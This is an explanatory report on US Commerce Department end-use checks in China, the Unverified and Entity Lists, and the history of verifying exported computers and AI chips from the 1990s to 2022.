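# US end-use checks in China, the Unverified List, and the verification of AI chip exports

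## How end-use checks work and what follows when one fails

An end-use check is a visit or inquiry in which the US government verifies that a foreign buyer is genuine and uses exported American goods as declared. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs these checks. It licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses and enforces the rules on them, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives totals of 1,033 for 2013 and 1,509 for 2023.

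End-use checks have been difficult to carry out in China, where they need the government's consent. Beijing limited and delayed that consent, and withheld it for about two years, until Washington began in October 2022 to hold Chinese companies accountable for the refusal. This history also matters for AI chips, because some of the proposed ways to confirm where exported chips are would need the host government's consent too.

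### Why officers visit, and why they have to ask

A regulator who approves an export relies on the exporter's account of who will receive the goods, where they will go and how they will be used. The EAR continue to apply to the goods abroad, so a buyer who ships them to a third country, or transfers them to another user in the same country, may need BIS's permission just as the exporter did. But the exporter's file will not show diversion, the movement of goods to a user, place or purpose that BIS did not authorize. If the buyer resells the goods a month after delivery, the paperwork will look the same. The direct way to detect diversion is to visit and check on the goods. Officers may check goods that needed no license as well as licensed ones, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Export Controls*, a guide for companies that trade with China.

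Advanced AI chips are now among the goods that matter most, because the Commerce Department believes the AI systems that run on them can speed up military planning and aid electronic warfare and surveillance. They are also valuable enough to smuggle. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro to China through companies in Southeast Asia. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a license requirement for advanced chips bound for buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil that have no American parent company.

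The United States can make a buyer's future access to American goods depend on how that buyer behaves anywhere in the world, but it cannot exercise police powers in another country without that country's consent. An officer of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in China therefore has no warrant, cannot force a door or seize a server, and in practice needs an appointment. The bureau's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) describes how a host government can stop a check without formally refusing it: its agencies may leave requests unanswered, prevent the scheduling of a visit, or decline to schedule one in good time. In China, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) decides whether a check goes ahead and arranges the visits.

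### One check from start to finish

BIS makes some end-use checks before an export and most after. Before BIS licenses the export or the goods ship, an officer may carry out a pre-license check, which examines the company to test whether the buyer is genuine. In a post-shipment verification, the officer asks after delivery to see the goods and how the buyer uses them. Of the 1,840 checks in fiscal year 2025, 54 were pre-license checks.

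That imbalance matters when a check fails. If officials cannot visit a buyer before the goods ship, BIS can refuse the license and the goods stay in the United States. If they cannot visit after delivery, the buyer already has the goods, BIS has learned nothing about the buyer, and its main remaining option is to restrict future shipments.

The fullest public description of the process is in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined checks aimed at diversion to Russia and Belarus. Export compliance specialists first choose which shipments to check by searching shipping records, license files and intelligence reports. They follow an annual targeting strategy that prioritizes sensitive dual-use goods, emerging technologies and regions of concern. Once a supervisor approves a choice, the specialist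 tries to get the license with its conditions, the export declaration, the airway bill or bill of lading, the invoice and, if possible, a photograph of the product from the exporter. Without these, the officer inspecting the shipment would have little to compare its contents with.

The specialist then notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the officer sets a date with the US embassy and the host government. Someone in the host country therefore knows about the visit in advance.

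Export control officers, whom BIS stations abroad, usually make the visit, and they carried out about 88 percent of the checks in fiscal year 2025. The officer goes to the shipment's final destination, asks to see the items, collects evidence such as photographs and documents, and writes a trip report that recommends a rating. A specialist then enters the result in BIS's case system, and a supervisor makes the final decision. BIS guidance gives specialists ten days to submit a favorable result and five days to submit any other, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), which covers China and Hong Kong.

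BIS uses three ratings:

- Favorable: the buyer is using the item in full compliance with the license terms and US regulations. No follow-up is necessary.
- Unfavorable: there are signs of noncompliance, such as unauthorized use or diversion. The specialist adds the parties to an internal watch list, which flags them for closer screening in later license applications, and opens an investigative lead, from which a criminal or administrative case may grow.
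- Unverified: the officer could not complete the check. The parties go on the watch list, and the specialist may nominate them for the public Unverified List.

"Full compliance" overstates what one visit can establish. The officer saw the goods in apparently proper use on the day of a scheduled visit, but they may be moved the next day.

The unverified rating covers very different situations. The officer may have found an empty office at the buyer's address, or a real company that could not produce the goods. A check can also be rated unverified when the company is real and has the goods, but its country's ministry never answered the request for a check. The rating is common. Among the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General counted 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. An unverified rating does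 not automatically lead to public listing. Of the 65 such ratings in fiscal year 2023, eight resulted in a listing.

### The Unverified List

The Unverified List names foreign parties whose legitimacy the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could not confirm because it could not complete an end-use check satisfactorily, for reasons outside the US government's control. BIS may list a party that cannot show what became of the goods, a party that it cannot locate or authenticate, or a party whose government's lack of cooperation prevents the check, according to eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country) to persons listed*, the official online text of the rule as it stood in August 2026. BIS explained in 2022 that it uses the list when there may not be enough information to justify placing a party on the harsher Entity List.

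The Unverified List also includes parties outside China. *Exports restricted to 18 entities added to unverified list* reported that only five of the 18 parties BIS added in April 2025 were Chinese. Six were in Finland, and the others were in Türkiye, Kazakhstan, Italy and Britain.

Listing does not stop trade with a party, but it makes the trade slower and more visible. It has three legal effects.

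First, BIS suspends license exceptions for any transaction that involves a listed party. These exceptions are standing permissions to ship certain controlled goods without applying for a license, provided the shipment meets set conditions. Goods that used to ship under an exception therefore now need a license application.

For goods that need no license, the exporter must first obtain a signed statement from the listed party. The buyer declares the end use, the end user and the country of final destination, and agrees not to use or pass on the goods in ways that the EAR prohibit. The buyer also agrees to cooperate with end-use checks, including checks on any transaction under the EAR in the past five years. A company that signs to receive a trivial item therefore accepts inspection of whatever else it bought under the EAR in that time. One statement can cover repeated shipments of the same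 items between the same parties if the exporter keeps a log.

A Chinese buyer can promise to open its premises and records for an end-use check, but that promise does not oblige China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) to schedule the visit.

Finally, the exporter must file an electronic declaration for every export of tangible goods subject to the EAR involving a listed party. The declaration gives BIS a record of shipments that might otherwise be too small or ordinary to appear in its data.

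BIS normally removes a party from the list once it has completed the kind of check that failed before, either a pre-license check or a post-shipment verification, and confirmed that the party is legitimate and reliable. If the host government's lack of cooperation makes a check impossible, BIS may accept another way of verifying the party, but the rule confines this to a "limited circumstance" and does not specify what evidence would be enough. The listed party applies in writing with its reasons and supporting information. The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement at BIS decides, and the rule sets no deadline.

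### The Entity List

The government can add a party to the Entity List if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that the party is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Since October 2022, a host government's sustained refusal to allow checks can count towards that risk, even if the company has done nothing wrong.

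The main consequence of being added to the Entity List is a license requirement. Each entry states which goods need a license and how officials will review applications. According to the Commerce Department, most entries cover goods of every classification, including low-technology consumer products that normally need no license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule allows almost no license exceptions. In November 2026, for example, BIS listed Megaspeed, a data-center company based in Singapore, and six other companies over the risk that they would divert advanced chips. Their entries take the usual severe form, requiring a license for "all items subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations) and setting a "presumption of denial", according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). BIS did not assert in the listing rule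 that any diversion had occurred.

How much a license requirement hurts a company depends on who is granting licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reports that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List, most of them for the chipmaker SMIC and the telecommunications company Huawei, while BIS granted 16 in the last three quarters of 2025. The report was written to flatter the later administration, and it compares a full presidential term with nine months, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by these factors.

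Entity List restrictions do not currently extend to a company just because listed parties own half or more of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule in 2025 to extend them to such companies, but then suspended it. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until January 10, 2027.

An interagency body, the End-User Review Committee, decides which parties are on the Entity List. Commerce chairs it, and the other members are the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member agency can propose a change, and the committee votes within 30 days unless all members agree to wait. Adding a party requires a majority vote, but removing one or modifying its entry requires a unanimous vote. A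 single department can therefore keep a company on the list against the wishes of all the others, unless they win on appeal. An agency that loses a vote can appeal through two higher interagency bodies and then to the President.

### One order under each list

In a hypothetical case, a factory in China orders three items from an American instrument maker. The first is a new measuring machine, which needs a license for China. The second is a controlled sensor to replace a broken one in a machine the factory bought four years ago, and a license exception covers it. The third is a box of hand tools, which needs no license. BIS has asked to inspect the four-year-old machine, but MOFCOM has not replied, and the officer has never reached the factory.

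| Item | Factory on neither list | Factory on the Unverified List | Factory on the Entity List (all items, presumption of denial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New machine | Exporter applies for a license | Exporter applies for a license and can expect closer scrutiny of the buyer | Exporter applies for a license; refusal is likely |
| Replacement sensor | Ships under the exception | Exception suspended; exporter applies for a license | Exporter applies for a license; refusal is likely |
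| Hand tools | Ship without a license | Ship once the factory signs the statement and the exporter files the declaration | Exporter applies for a license; refusal is likely |

The factory can still get its tools while it is on the Unverified List, but by signing for them it agrees to an inspection of the old machine. The broken sensor is probably the most serious problem, because a repair that used to take one shipment now can't go ahead without a licensing decision. If the factory were on the Entity List instead, it would probably lose all three items.

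Suppose MOFCOM then allows the check and the officer finds the old machine where it should be. If the factory is on the Unverified List, BIS can remove it based on that visit. If it is on the Entity List, the visit is only evidence supporting a removal request, which every department on the committee has to approve.

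## From the 1990s to 2004: exported computers and the agreement on visits

Until 1998, American officials could not inspect exported goods in China after delivery. They had asked for permission since the early 1980s, but China had refused on grounds of sovereignty. The refusal became a political issue in the United States because of high-performance computers, which could forecast the weather or help design a nuclear warhead. Senator Fred Thompson called these computers "the king of dual-use technologies" at a hearing of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that he chaired in 2000.

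In 1996 the executive branch gave computer exporters much of the responsibility for telling civilian buyers from military ones. It rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and grouped countries into four tiers of rising concern. China was in the third tier, along with Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. A company could ship a computer of between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country without a license if the company itself determined that the buyer was civilian. GAO noted in 1998 that the company had to record the end user's name and address and the end use of each computer. Exports of these computers to China rose from 23 in 1996 to 123 in 1997.

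### The computer sent to Changsha

In December 1996 a Hong Kong reseller for the American manufacturer Sun Microsystems sold one of these computers to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The machine changed hands before delivery, and in March 1997 it went instead to a "Changsha Science and Technology Institute" in Hunan province. The reseller told Sun that this was an educational institute.

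A senior American enforcement official asked the US embassy in Beijing about the institute, and an officer there asked China's trade ministry. The ministry at first denied any link to the military. Later it called back and said that the real buyer was Yuanwang, a company that was part of the state commission that ran China's defense industry. It said the institute did not exist and the end-use statements were fictitious. The ministry also asserted that Sun had known about Yuanwang's military ties. It treated the matter as a misunderstanding between two private parties and declined to help recover the computer, but the computer was back in the United States by November 6, 1997.

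The usual paperwork had accompanied the sale, but it was worthless. American officials learned who had the computer when the Chinese ministry changed its first answer, which it did not have to do.

In another case from the decade, the exporter itself had broken the law. New World Transtechnology, a company in Galveston, Texas, pleaded guilty in December 1996 to charges over its illegal export of computers to a Chinese nuclear equipment factory four years earlier, and the court fined it $10,000. Concern also extended beyond computers. The House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC* lists machine tools, computers and commercial satellites as the three main subjects of a bipartisan congressional inquiry that reported in 1999. The committee approved its final report unanimously, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*.

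### A duty to check every machine

Congress acted before that inquiry began, after learning that companies had shipped high-performance computers without a license to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China. It put new rules into the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998, which became law on November 18, 1997. The rules, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. If any of five agencies objected within ten days, the exporter needed a license.

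The act also required the Secretary of Commerce to carry out a post-shipment verification of "each digital computer" above that level sent to those countries. Every year the secretary had to give Congress a list of these computers, with each one's destination, intended user and verification result, and a detailed explanation for each one left unchecked.

This early attempt to verify the location of computing power was ambitious because it covered every computer above a threshold, whereas ordinary end-use checks cover a sample. Officers had to ask much the same questions that come up today about AI chips. Commerce instructed them to record the computer's serial number and, if possible, find out whether anyone had upgraded it. If the buyer had resold it, they were to get the new address. They also had to ask who could use it remotely and for what purpose, and to note whether security at the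 site seemed too strict for a commercial business.

GAO published the results for the first year, up to November 17, 1998:

| Destination | Computers exported | Computers checked | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Egypt | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| 13 other countries | 24 | 7 | 29% |
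| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

The shares outside China were low partly because the act set no deadline. Officers had not yet checked 96 computers there, but Commerce had planned or requested visits to 87 of them. Of the unchecked computers in China, Commerce had requests pending for three and had given up on the other 187, telling GAO that trying to see them would be futile.

Of those 187 computers, 105 had reached China before June 1998. That month, the Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Foreign Trade and Economic Cooperation, the forerunner of the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), signed a memorandum on end-use visits, which China would not apply to earlier shipments. The memorandum was not legally binding, and China's conditions greatly weakened it. China held that it could decline American requests. Its ministry would conduct any verification, and American staff could attend if invited.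 The ministry chose the date and would allow no check more than six months after a computer had arrived. The Clinton administration kept the full terms secret because China objected to their publication.

The remaining 82 computers arrived after the memorandum but without an end-user certificate, a document in which the Chinese government vouches for the buyer. American rules had not required exporters to get one. Commerce began requiring certificates for computers shipped after February 11, 1999, although the Chinese office that issued them reportedly had a staff of five. According to BIS guidance from the early 2000s, the Chinese government did not issue certificates for companies that were not Chinese legal entities.

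Congress could order the Commerce Department to check every computer, but China could still refuse to let inspectors in. The act required an explanation for any check that did not take place, but it did not make later sales depend on access, and exports continued. Between February 1998 and March 1999, the reviewing agencies let 442 of 503 proposed computer sales to China go ahead without a license.

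A completed check also established less than the act's supporters may have hoped. All 104 were favorable, but the officers had no special training in computers and could do little beyond confirming that the machine was there. (One unfinished check, outside China, had found a possible diversion of two machines to a military user.) To find out what a computer was calculating, someone would have had to go through its internal records, which was expensive and intrusive. By 1996 researchers had proposed a technical substitute for visits: tags that would combine encryption, satellite positioning and wireless links to report where an exported machine was. But the tags needed the cooperation of buyers and of every competing seller.

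Meanwhile, it was becoming harder to define which computers officers should check. In April 1998 Los Alamos National Laboratory took four days and $150,000 to build a computer of 37,905 MTOPS from 70 ordinary processors. Each processor contributed about 540 MTOPS, far below the 2,000 at which checks became mandatory. A buyer with the same skills could have assembled a machine well above that threshold from parts that required no check. Commerce warned that faster and cheaper computers would soon make the checks impossible, but gave GAO no analysis of when. In July 1999 the executive branch announced that it would raise the notification level from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS. Congress later tied the checking threshold to the notification level, so that the two would rise together.

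### GAO's review of 428 checks

In January 2004 GAO published a broader study of all kinds of dual-use goods. Its staff analyzed Commerce's licensing data for fiscal years 2000 to 2002 and read the trip reports and cables from post-shipment verifications in eight "countries of concern", including China, India, Israel and Russia. They surveyed the 35 agents who had made such checks, and 26 replied. They also watched a team at work in Russia and interviewed 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia.

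Commerce had approved 26,340 licenses in the three years, 7,680 of them for countries of concern, including 2,644 for China. It had completed 428 post-shipment verifications in countries of concern, equal to about 6 percent of the licenses for those countries. Officials rated 82 percent of the checks, or roughly 350, favorable.

In 62 of the favorable checks, no agent had seen the item. Sometimes it was somewhere else, or the buyer had built it into another product or used it up. In a later case, in January 2003, agents visited a Russian company that had imported thermal imaging cameras for demonstrations. All but one of the cameras were in the field, so the agents talked to company officials and recorded a favorable result. Agents had also made 104 of the 428 checks at the office of the importer, which might only have resold the goods. They rated 57 of those checks favorable without visiting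 the company that used the item.

Officials also monitored license conditions poorly. Nearly all the licenses for countries of concern carried conditions, such as a ban on military use or a limit on how fine a circuit a chipmaking tool could be used to make. Yet nine of the 25 companies reported that American officials had neither asked about the conditions nor tried to verify compliance. Only five had a copy of the conditions. Over three-quarters of the agents who answered the survey had no training in electronics, telecommunications and several other fields that together accounted for 89 percent of the checks.

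One visit in China went much better. In February 2003 engineers from the Commerce and Defense Departments spent a day studying the chipmaking equipment named on a license. They then examined the equipment in China and concluded that the company was complying with the license conditions. So it was possible to verify use, at least for a large installed tool, if the right people prepared for the visit and the host let them in.

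GAO named China as the clearest case of a government restricting access. China required Commerce to follow a set of protocols and, according to Commerce officials, limited the number of checks each year. The public version of the study does not state that limit. By contrast, officials in Washington did not have to tell Russia or Hong Kong about planned checks. India had refused some visits but opened every facility that agents asked to see in May 2003.

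Commerce accepted the recommendations but disputed the conclusion. It argued that a check is valid only for one place and time and was never meant to police license conditions over the life of a machine, and that visits also helped it judge a buyer's later applications. GAO replied that Commerce had called the checks the first line of defense after export in its own guidance, and that Commerce officials had described them as a minor influence on licensing. Commerce conceded that the cases GAO had cited should not have been rated favorable, and said they would not be under a new protocol.

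GAO's study does not show how many of the favorable results were wrong, because its staff did not go back and inspect the goods, and 25 companies is a small group. It does show that "favorable" ratings covered both checks in which a machine was inspected and checks in which it was only discussed. Later totals of favorable checks, in China or elsewhere, may therefore include both kinds.

Bad results had few consequences at the time. Worldwide, 81 unfavorable checks put 53 companies on Commerce's internal watch list, and officials told GAO that no closed enforcement case had begun with a check. The Unverified List already existed, but Commerce described it as a "red flag" that called for extra vigilance from exporters.

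### The understanding of April 2004

The United States and China were negotiating a new arrangement while GAO did its work. The negotiations ended on April 21, 2004, at a meeting of the Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade, a forum the two governments had used for trade disputes since 1983. *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004), the American summary of the meeting, describes an "End-Use Visit Understanding" between the Commerce Department and MOFCOM. The understanding set procedures for visits, which the summary does not describe, and a way to consult on problems. The American side hoped it would lead to more high-technology exports.

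At first the arrangement appeared to work. Kenneth Juster, the under secretary who ran BIS, told reporters that October that American teams were visiting on the agreed schedule without "any resistance" and had found no diversions, according to *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004). Juster was speaking less than six months after the signing, about an agreement his own agency had negotiated, and the teams had checked only sites that China had agreed to open.

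The agreement is classified. Most of what outsiders know about its terms comes from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, whose majority staff described them in a report about two decades later. In their account:

- China must accept each request before a visit can take place.
- The United States may have only one full-time export control officer in China to conduct checks.
- The officer must request a check within 180 days of shipment. In other countries, officers can check goods for up to five years.

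The report's notes trace all three terms to a May 2023 essay by Stephen Coonen, so the report and the essay count as one source. Coonen, a former Defense Department export control official and a fierce critic of the system, called the agreement "an invitation for diversion".

Other documents confirm that the agreement exists, but not its terms. BIS mentioned it in its annual report for fiscal year 2004, and a press release from BIS (2006) adds that it took the form of an exchange of letters. Coonen's version has some indirect support. In 1998 China had insisted on its right to decline requests and on a six-month cutoff, so the first and third terms look like positions carried over from then. The limit to one officer is less certain, because the same passage of the committee's report mentions two American export control officers in China between 2016 and 2021 without explaining the difference,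 and Juster had spoken of "teams" in 2004.

There is very little on the record from the Chinese side. A ministry official told GAO in September 2003 that the coming arrangement would widen the range of goods open to checks. In April 2006 the two ministries reviewed progress together and, according to the American release, continued to recognize that "full implementation" was essential. The wording suggests that implementation was still incomplete, though it may have been routine diplomatic language.

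### What each term does to a check

The need for consent affects both the number of results and what they mean. Suppose that ten of 100 Chinese buyers divert their machines. If the ministry allows visits to the 90 honest buyers and to only two of the others, officers complete 92 checks and rate 90 of them favorable. The record then shows 98 percent compliance when the true figure is 90 percent. The ministry may instead turn down requests because its office is small or because relations with Washington are bad that month, in which case the completed checks may be a small but fair sample. American officials can't easily tell which is happening, because they see the same refusal either way.

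The limit of one officer restricted how many checks could be done. From 2000 to 2002, Commerce approved about 880 licenses a year for China. To see the goods from each license once, one person would have had to make three or four visits every working day, in a country the size of the United States, not counting pre-license checks. Elsewhere, BIS increased the number of checks by sending teams from the United States, which completed about 40 checks per trip in India and Hong Kong in 2003. If the committee's account is right, China could refuse such teams.

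The 180-day window probably does the most damage, because the buyer knows when the risk of a new inspection request ends. A machine tool or a computer can be useful for years. If BIS has made no request in the first 180 days, the buyer can then move the machine without fear of a visit, and BIS cannot request one in response to a tip it receives in the eighth month. The window also starts at shipment, so part of it passes while the goods are in transit or still in their crates, when an officer can at most confirm delivery, not how the goods are used.

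The visit can also come more than 100 days after the request, according to data obtained by House Foreign Affairs Committee staff. This figure does not depend on Coonen, but it describes slow cases, and the report gives no average. If BIS makes its request on the last permitted day and waits 100 days, its officer sees the goods about nine months after shipment, which is close to the latest that anyone checks them.

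The harm from the wait depends on the goods. After 100 days, an officer can still identify a machine by its serial number, and few companies would dismantle a diverted chipmaking tool and bring it back for a visit if it were large. A server is easy to move, so a company with that much notice could return one to its declared address. It could also change what any machine appears to be doing. The committee's staff wanted visits within 24 hours of a request, which would remove most of these opportunities, but a government that insists on approving each visit is unlikely to agree.

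A buyer has good reason to press the ministry for a quick visit while waiting for a license, but not after receiving the goods. No public account of the agreement mentions a penalty for refusing a visit. In 2004, however, Juster described a general policy under which BIS could be more flexible about licenses for countries that allowed checks, but not for countries that denied them. For China, this threat covered only a small amount of trade. Jochum (2002), testifying as the assistant secretary of commerce in charge of licensing, had put approved exports to China at between $175 million and $500 million a year, less than 1 percent of all US exports there. To carry out the threat, BIS would also have had to turn away American exporters, whose sales to China the agreement was supposed to increase.

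## 2005 to September 2022: few checks, then a halt

### About one check a week

The fullest public figures on how the 2004 agreement worked cover 2016 to 2021. In those years, American officers made an average of 55 checks a year in China, while roughly 4,000 export licenses were active, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Its staff concluded that BIS had probably verified less than 1.5 percent of the licenses.

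Checks stopped in 2020, so the six-year average of 55 a year understates the earlier pace. That average amounts to about 330 checks in total. If nearly all of them took place before the spring of 2020, officers were making about 80 a year until then.

The committee's staff count two officers in those years but do not explain why, when the agreement allowed only one full-time officer. They cite Stephen Coonen's essay for both numbers. A second officer may have made checks part-time, or the staff may have counted an officer based in Hong Kong. Either way, a shortage of officers probably did not keep the total down. Fifty-five checks a year is about one a week for a single person, far below the pace of the American teams that visited India and Hong Kong in 2003. The committee does not report how many checks BIS requested, so its figures can't show how much of the low total was due to Chinese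 refusals and how much to BIS requesting few checks.

Coonen (2023), in *Emerging Technology and the Failure of US Export Control Policies*, argued that more staff and money would not help because the agreement itself made end use impossible to verify. Coonen said the United States should refuse most dual-use exports to China until it had a better agreement, and cited the American components in the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023 as proof of diversion. The balloon shows that American parts reach the Chinese military, but it is weak evidence about end-use checks. Many American components need no license for China, as Coonen complained in the same testimony, so the parts may have reached the military without a licensed buyer diverting them.

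### How a warning became a rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had been publicizing failed checks since June 2002, when it published the first Unverified List. Nine of the 11 names in BIS's *List of Unverified Persons in Foreign Countries* (2002) were Chinese, including an airport builder, two oilfield survey organizations and two aircraft manufacturers. The names were heavily concentrated in China, given that BIS agents had made more than 1,000 checks in 86 countries the year before, according to BIS's *The Commerce Department Advises Exporters of Unverified End-users* (2002).

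At first, an exporter dealing with a listed party only had to look into the transaction, and could ship without a new license if the answers were satisfactory. BIS could list a party because the host government, the buyer or the consignee had not cooperated, or merely because the party was affiliated with another listed party.

*Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2013), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, gave the Unverified List its present legal effects when it came into force on January 21, 2014. BIS explained that the public had raised concerns about how to deal with a red flag once the government had identified one. BIS also removed every name from the old list and started again, and stopped treating affiliation as sufficient grounds for listing.

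The more important change for China came in 2013, when BIS began sending uncooperative companies to the Entity List and kept the Unverified List for other failures, including those caused by a host government. The two lists had overlapped since 2008, when BIS became able to put a company on the Entity List for obstructing a check, for example by denying access or giving false information. BIS reasoned that there might be no basis for an Entity List entry if the company's own conduct had nothing to do with the failed check.

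This was fair to companies, but it limited the consequences of a government's refusal to allow a check. If MOFCOM ignored a request, BIS could put the buyer on the milder Unverified List, but under this reasoning it would normally go no further.

BIS offered companies another option when a government did not cooperate. In the one example it gave, the American exporter visits the buyer at the buyer's request and gives BIS enough information to settle its questions. An exporter knows the product well and may notice a missing machine, but it also wants to keep the customer.

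### The additions of 2019 and 2022

In April 2019 BIS added 50 parties to the Unverified List, including 37 in mainland China and six in Hong Kong, according to the Federal Register (2019). The mainland parties included Renmin University, several institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a technical center of the Japanese car-parts maker Aisin. BIS removed ten parties in the same rule, three of them Chinese: a metals company, a university and a marine salvage bureau. BIS listed the possible reasons for a failed check but did not say which applied to each new party.

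Kevin Wolf, a former head of export licensing at the Commerce Department, expected American suppliers to sometimes treat the listing as an embargo because of the hassle. "It has a practical effect that's greater than the legal effect," he told Bartz and Freifeld (2019) in *U.S. puts 37 Chinese companies and schools on red-flag 'unverified' list*. The two reporters also wrote that the department puts organizations on the Unverified List for declining to answer questions about their use of American goods, although BIS had made that a ground for the Entity List instead in 2013. A customer or an investor could easily make the same mistake and take an Unverified List entry as a sign that the company had something to hide.

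MOFCOM's spokesman, Gao Feng, accused the United States of smearing Chinese firms and demanded that it remove them from the list as soon as possible. Removing any firm still waiting for an end-use visit depended partly on MOFCOM.

BIS added another 33 parties to the Unverified List on February 8, 2022, all of them Chinese. They included Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which makes lithography machines for printing circuits on chips, and departments of two universities. The list then included more than 100 parties in China, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Commerce Adds 33 Chinese Companies to the Unverified List* (2022).

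This time BIS openly aimed the listing at Beijing as well as at exporters. Matthew Axelrod, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, said in BIS's press release *Commerce Adds 33 Parties in the People’s Republic of China* (2022) that the additions would "signal to the PRC government the importance of their cooperation" in scheduling checks. BIS cautioned in the same release that a listing did not mean it had specific security concerns about the party. BIS was therefore burdening companies it had not accused of anything, partly to influence a ministry they did not control. MOFCOM responded that Washington should correct its "wrongdoings", Rappler reported.

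### WuXi Biologics

The best-documented case among the February 2022 additions is WuXi Biologics, a large company that develops and makes biological drugs for other firms. BIS listed two of its subsidiaries, one in Wuxi and one in Shanghai.

The company had been importing hollow fiber filters and controllers for bioreactors, the vessels in which it grows cells. The United States controls some such equipment because it could also help produce biological weapons. In a statement published by Pharmaceutical Outsourcing as *WuXi Biologics Releases Statement Regarding US Commerce Announcement*, the company said that it had received Commerce Department approval for these imports for ten years and had never resold the items. It added that officials normally confirmed this on site but had not completed the process for two years because of the pandemic. The company is an interested party, but BIS did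 not accuse it of diversion, and BIS's later decisions are consistent with its account.

WuXi Biologics' shares fell by more than a quarter on February 8, and by the end of the week the company had lost nearly HK$100 billion ($13 billion) in market value, according to BioCentury (2022). Chris Chen, the chief executive, told BioCentury that operations would be largely unaffected and that the listing should last no more than a couple of months. He was right about operations, and the company was still reporting no significant impact that summer, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Exclusive-Wuxi Biologics takes step to getting off U.S. 'unverified'*, a Reuters story. The loss in value therefore came from investors' fears about what might follow, and perhaps from wider worries about relations between the US and China, rather than from stopped shipments.

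The process took longer than Chen had predicted. The company expected an inspection in April, but COVID-19 disrupted it. American officials visited the Wuxi subsidiary in June, in coordination with MOFCOM, and BIS removed the subsidiary from the list on October 7 (WuXi Biologics 2022). A willing company with a great deal at stake therefore waited about four months for a visit and nearly four more for BIS to act on the result.

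Caixin's *U.S. Removes Chinese Biotech Subsidiary From ‘Unverified List’* (2022) said the Shanghai subsidiary would stay on the list "for the foreseeable future", but BIS removed it ten weeks later, on December 16, after another on-site check. Both removals came close to the schedule the company had given investors in June, when it hoped to resolve one listing by September and the other by the end of the year. The tougher policy that BIS adopted in October 2022 therefore may not explain the quick change.

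### When the checks stopped

BIS officials have dated the halt only roughly. Axelrod (2023) told Congress that before the policy change of October 2022 the Chinese government had not allowed a check "in over two years". Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024) reports that Kevin Kurland, Axelrod's deputy, repeated the statement almost word for word in January 2024. Both officials spoke for the same agency, and neither gave the date of the last check before the halt. Their account implies that the halt began no later than the autumn of 2020. The WuXi Biologics statement of February 2022, which cited two years of missed checks, suggests that it began in early 2020.

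The June 2022 visit to the Wuxi subsidiary conflicts with this account if the officials meant that no checks took place until October, but they may have been speaking loosely. A halt from early 2020 to June 2022 would still have lasted more than two years, and it could have ended, for at least one prominent company, a few months before the new policy. The company is unlikely to have invented the visit, because BIS normally removes a party from the list only after completing a check. So at least one Chinese company got its check while the Unverified List was still the only threat.

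Outside China, BIS continued its checks at close to the usual scale. Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of BIS, testified to about 1,151 checks in around 54 countries, roughly 75 percent of them favorable (Shepardson 2023). The article does not give a year for that total, but the licensing figures beside it are for fiscal year 2022 (October 2021 to September 2022), and the checks most likely are too. If so, the halt in China covered that whole year except the months after the June visit.

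### Three explanations for the halt

The pandemic is the only usual explanation that the people involved directly linked to missed checks. WuXi Biologics blamed it for both the two-year gap and the missed visit in April 2022, when Shanghai was under lockdown. The timing also fits, because China closed its borders to most foreigners in March 2020. An officer already living in Beijing did not have to cross a border, but could still face quarantine when traveling within China, and many sites were closed to visitors.

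Pandemic travel rules can't account for the full length of the halt. China was not locked down everywhere for the whole two and a half years, and MOFCOM arranged a visit in June 2022. Checks also resumed in late 2022, before China dropped quarantine for arriving travelers in January 2023. An American official told Reuters in July 2022 that, COVID aside, progress depended on whether China agreed to schedule the checks. At least one US official therefore saw China's consent as a separate problem, though this does not show that MOFCOM was using the pandemic as an excuse.

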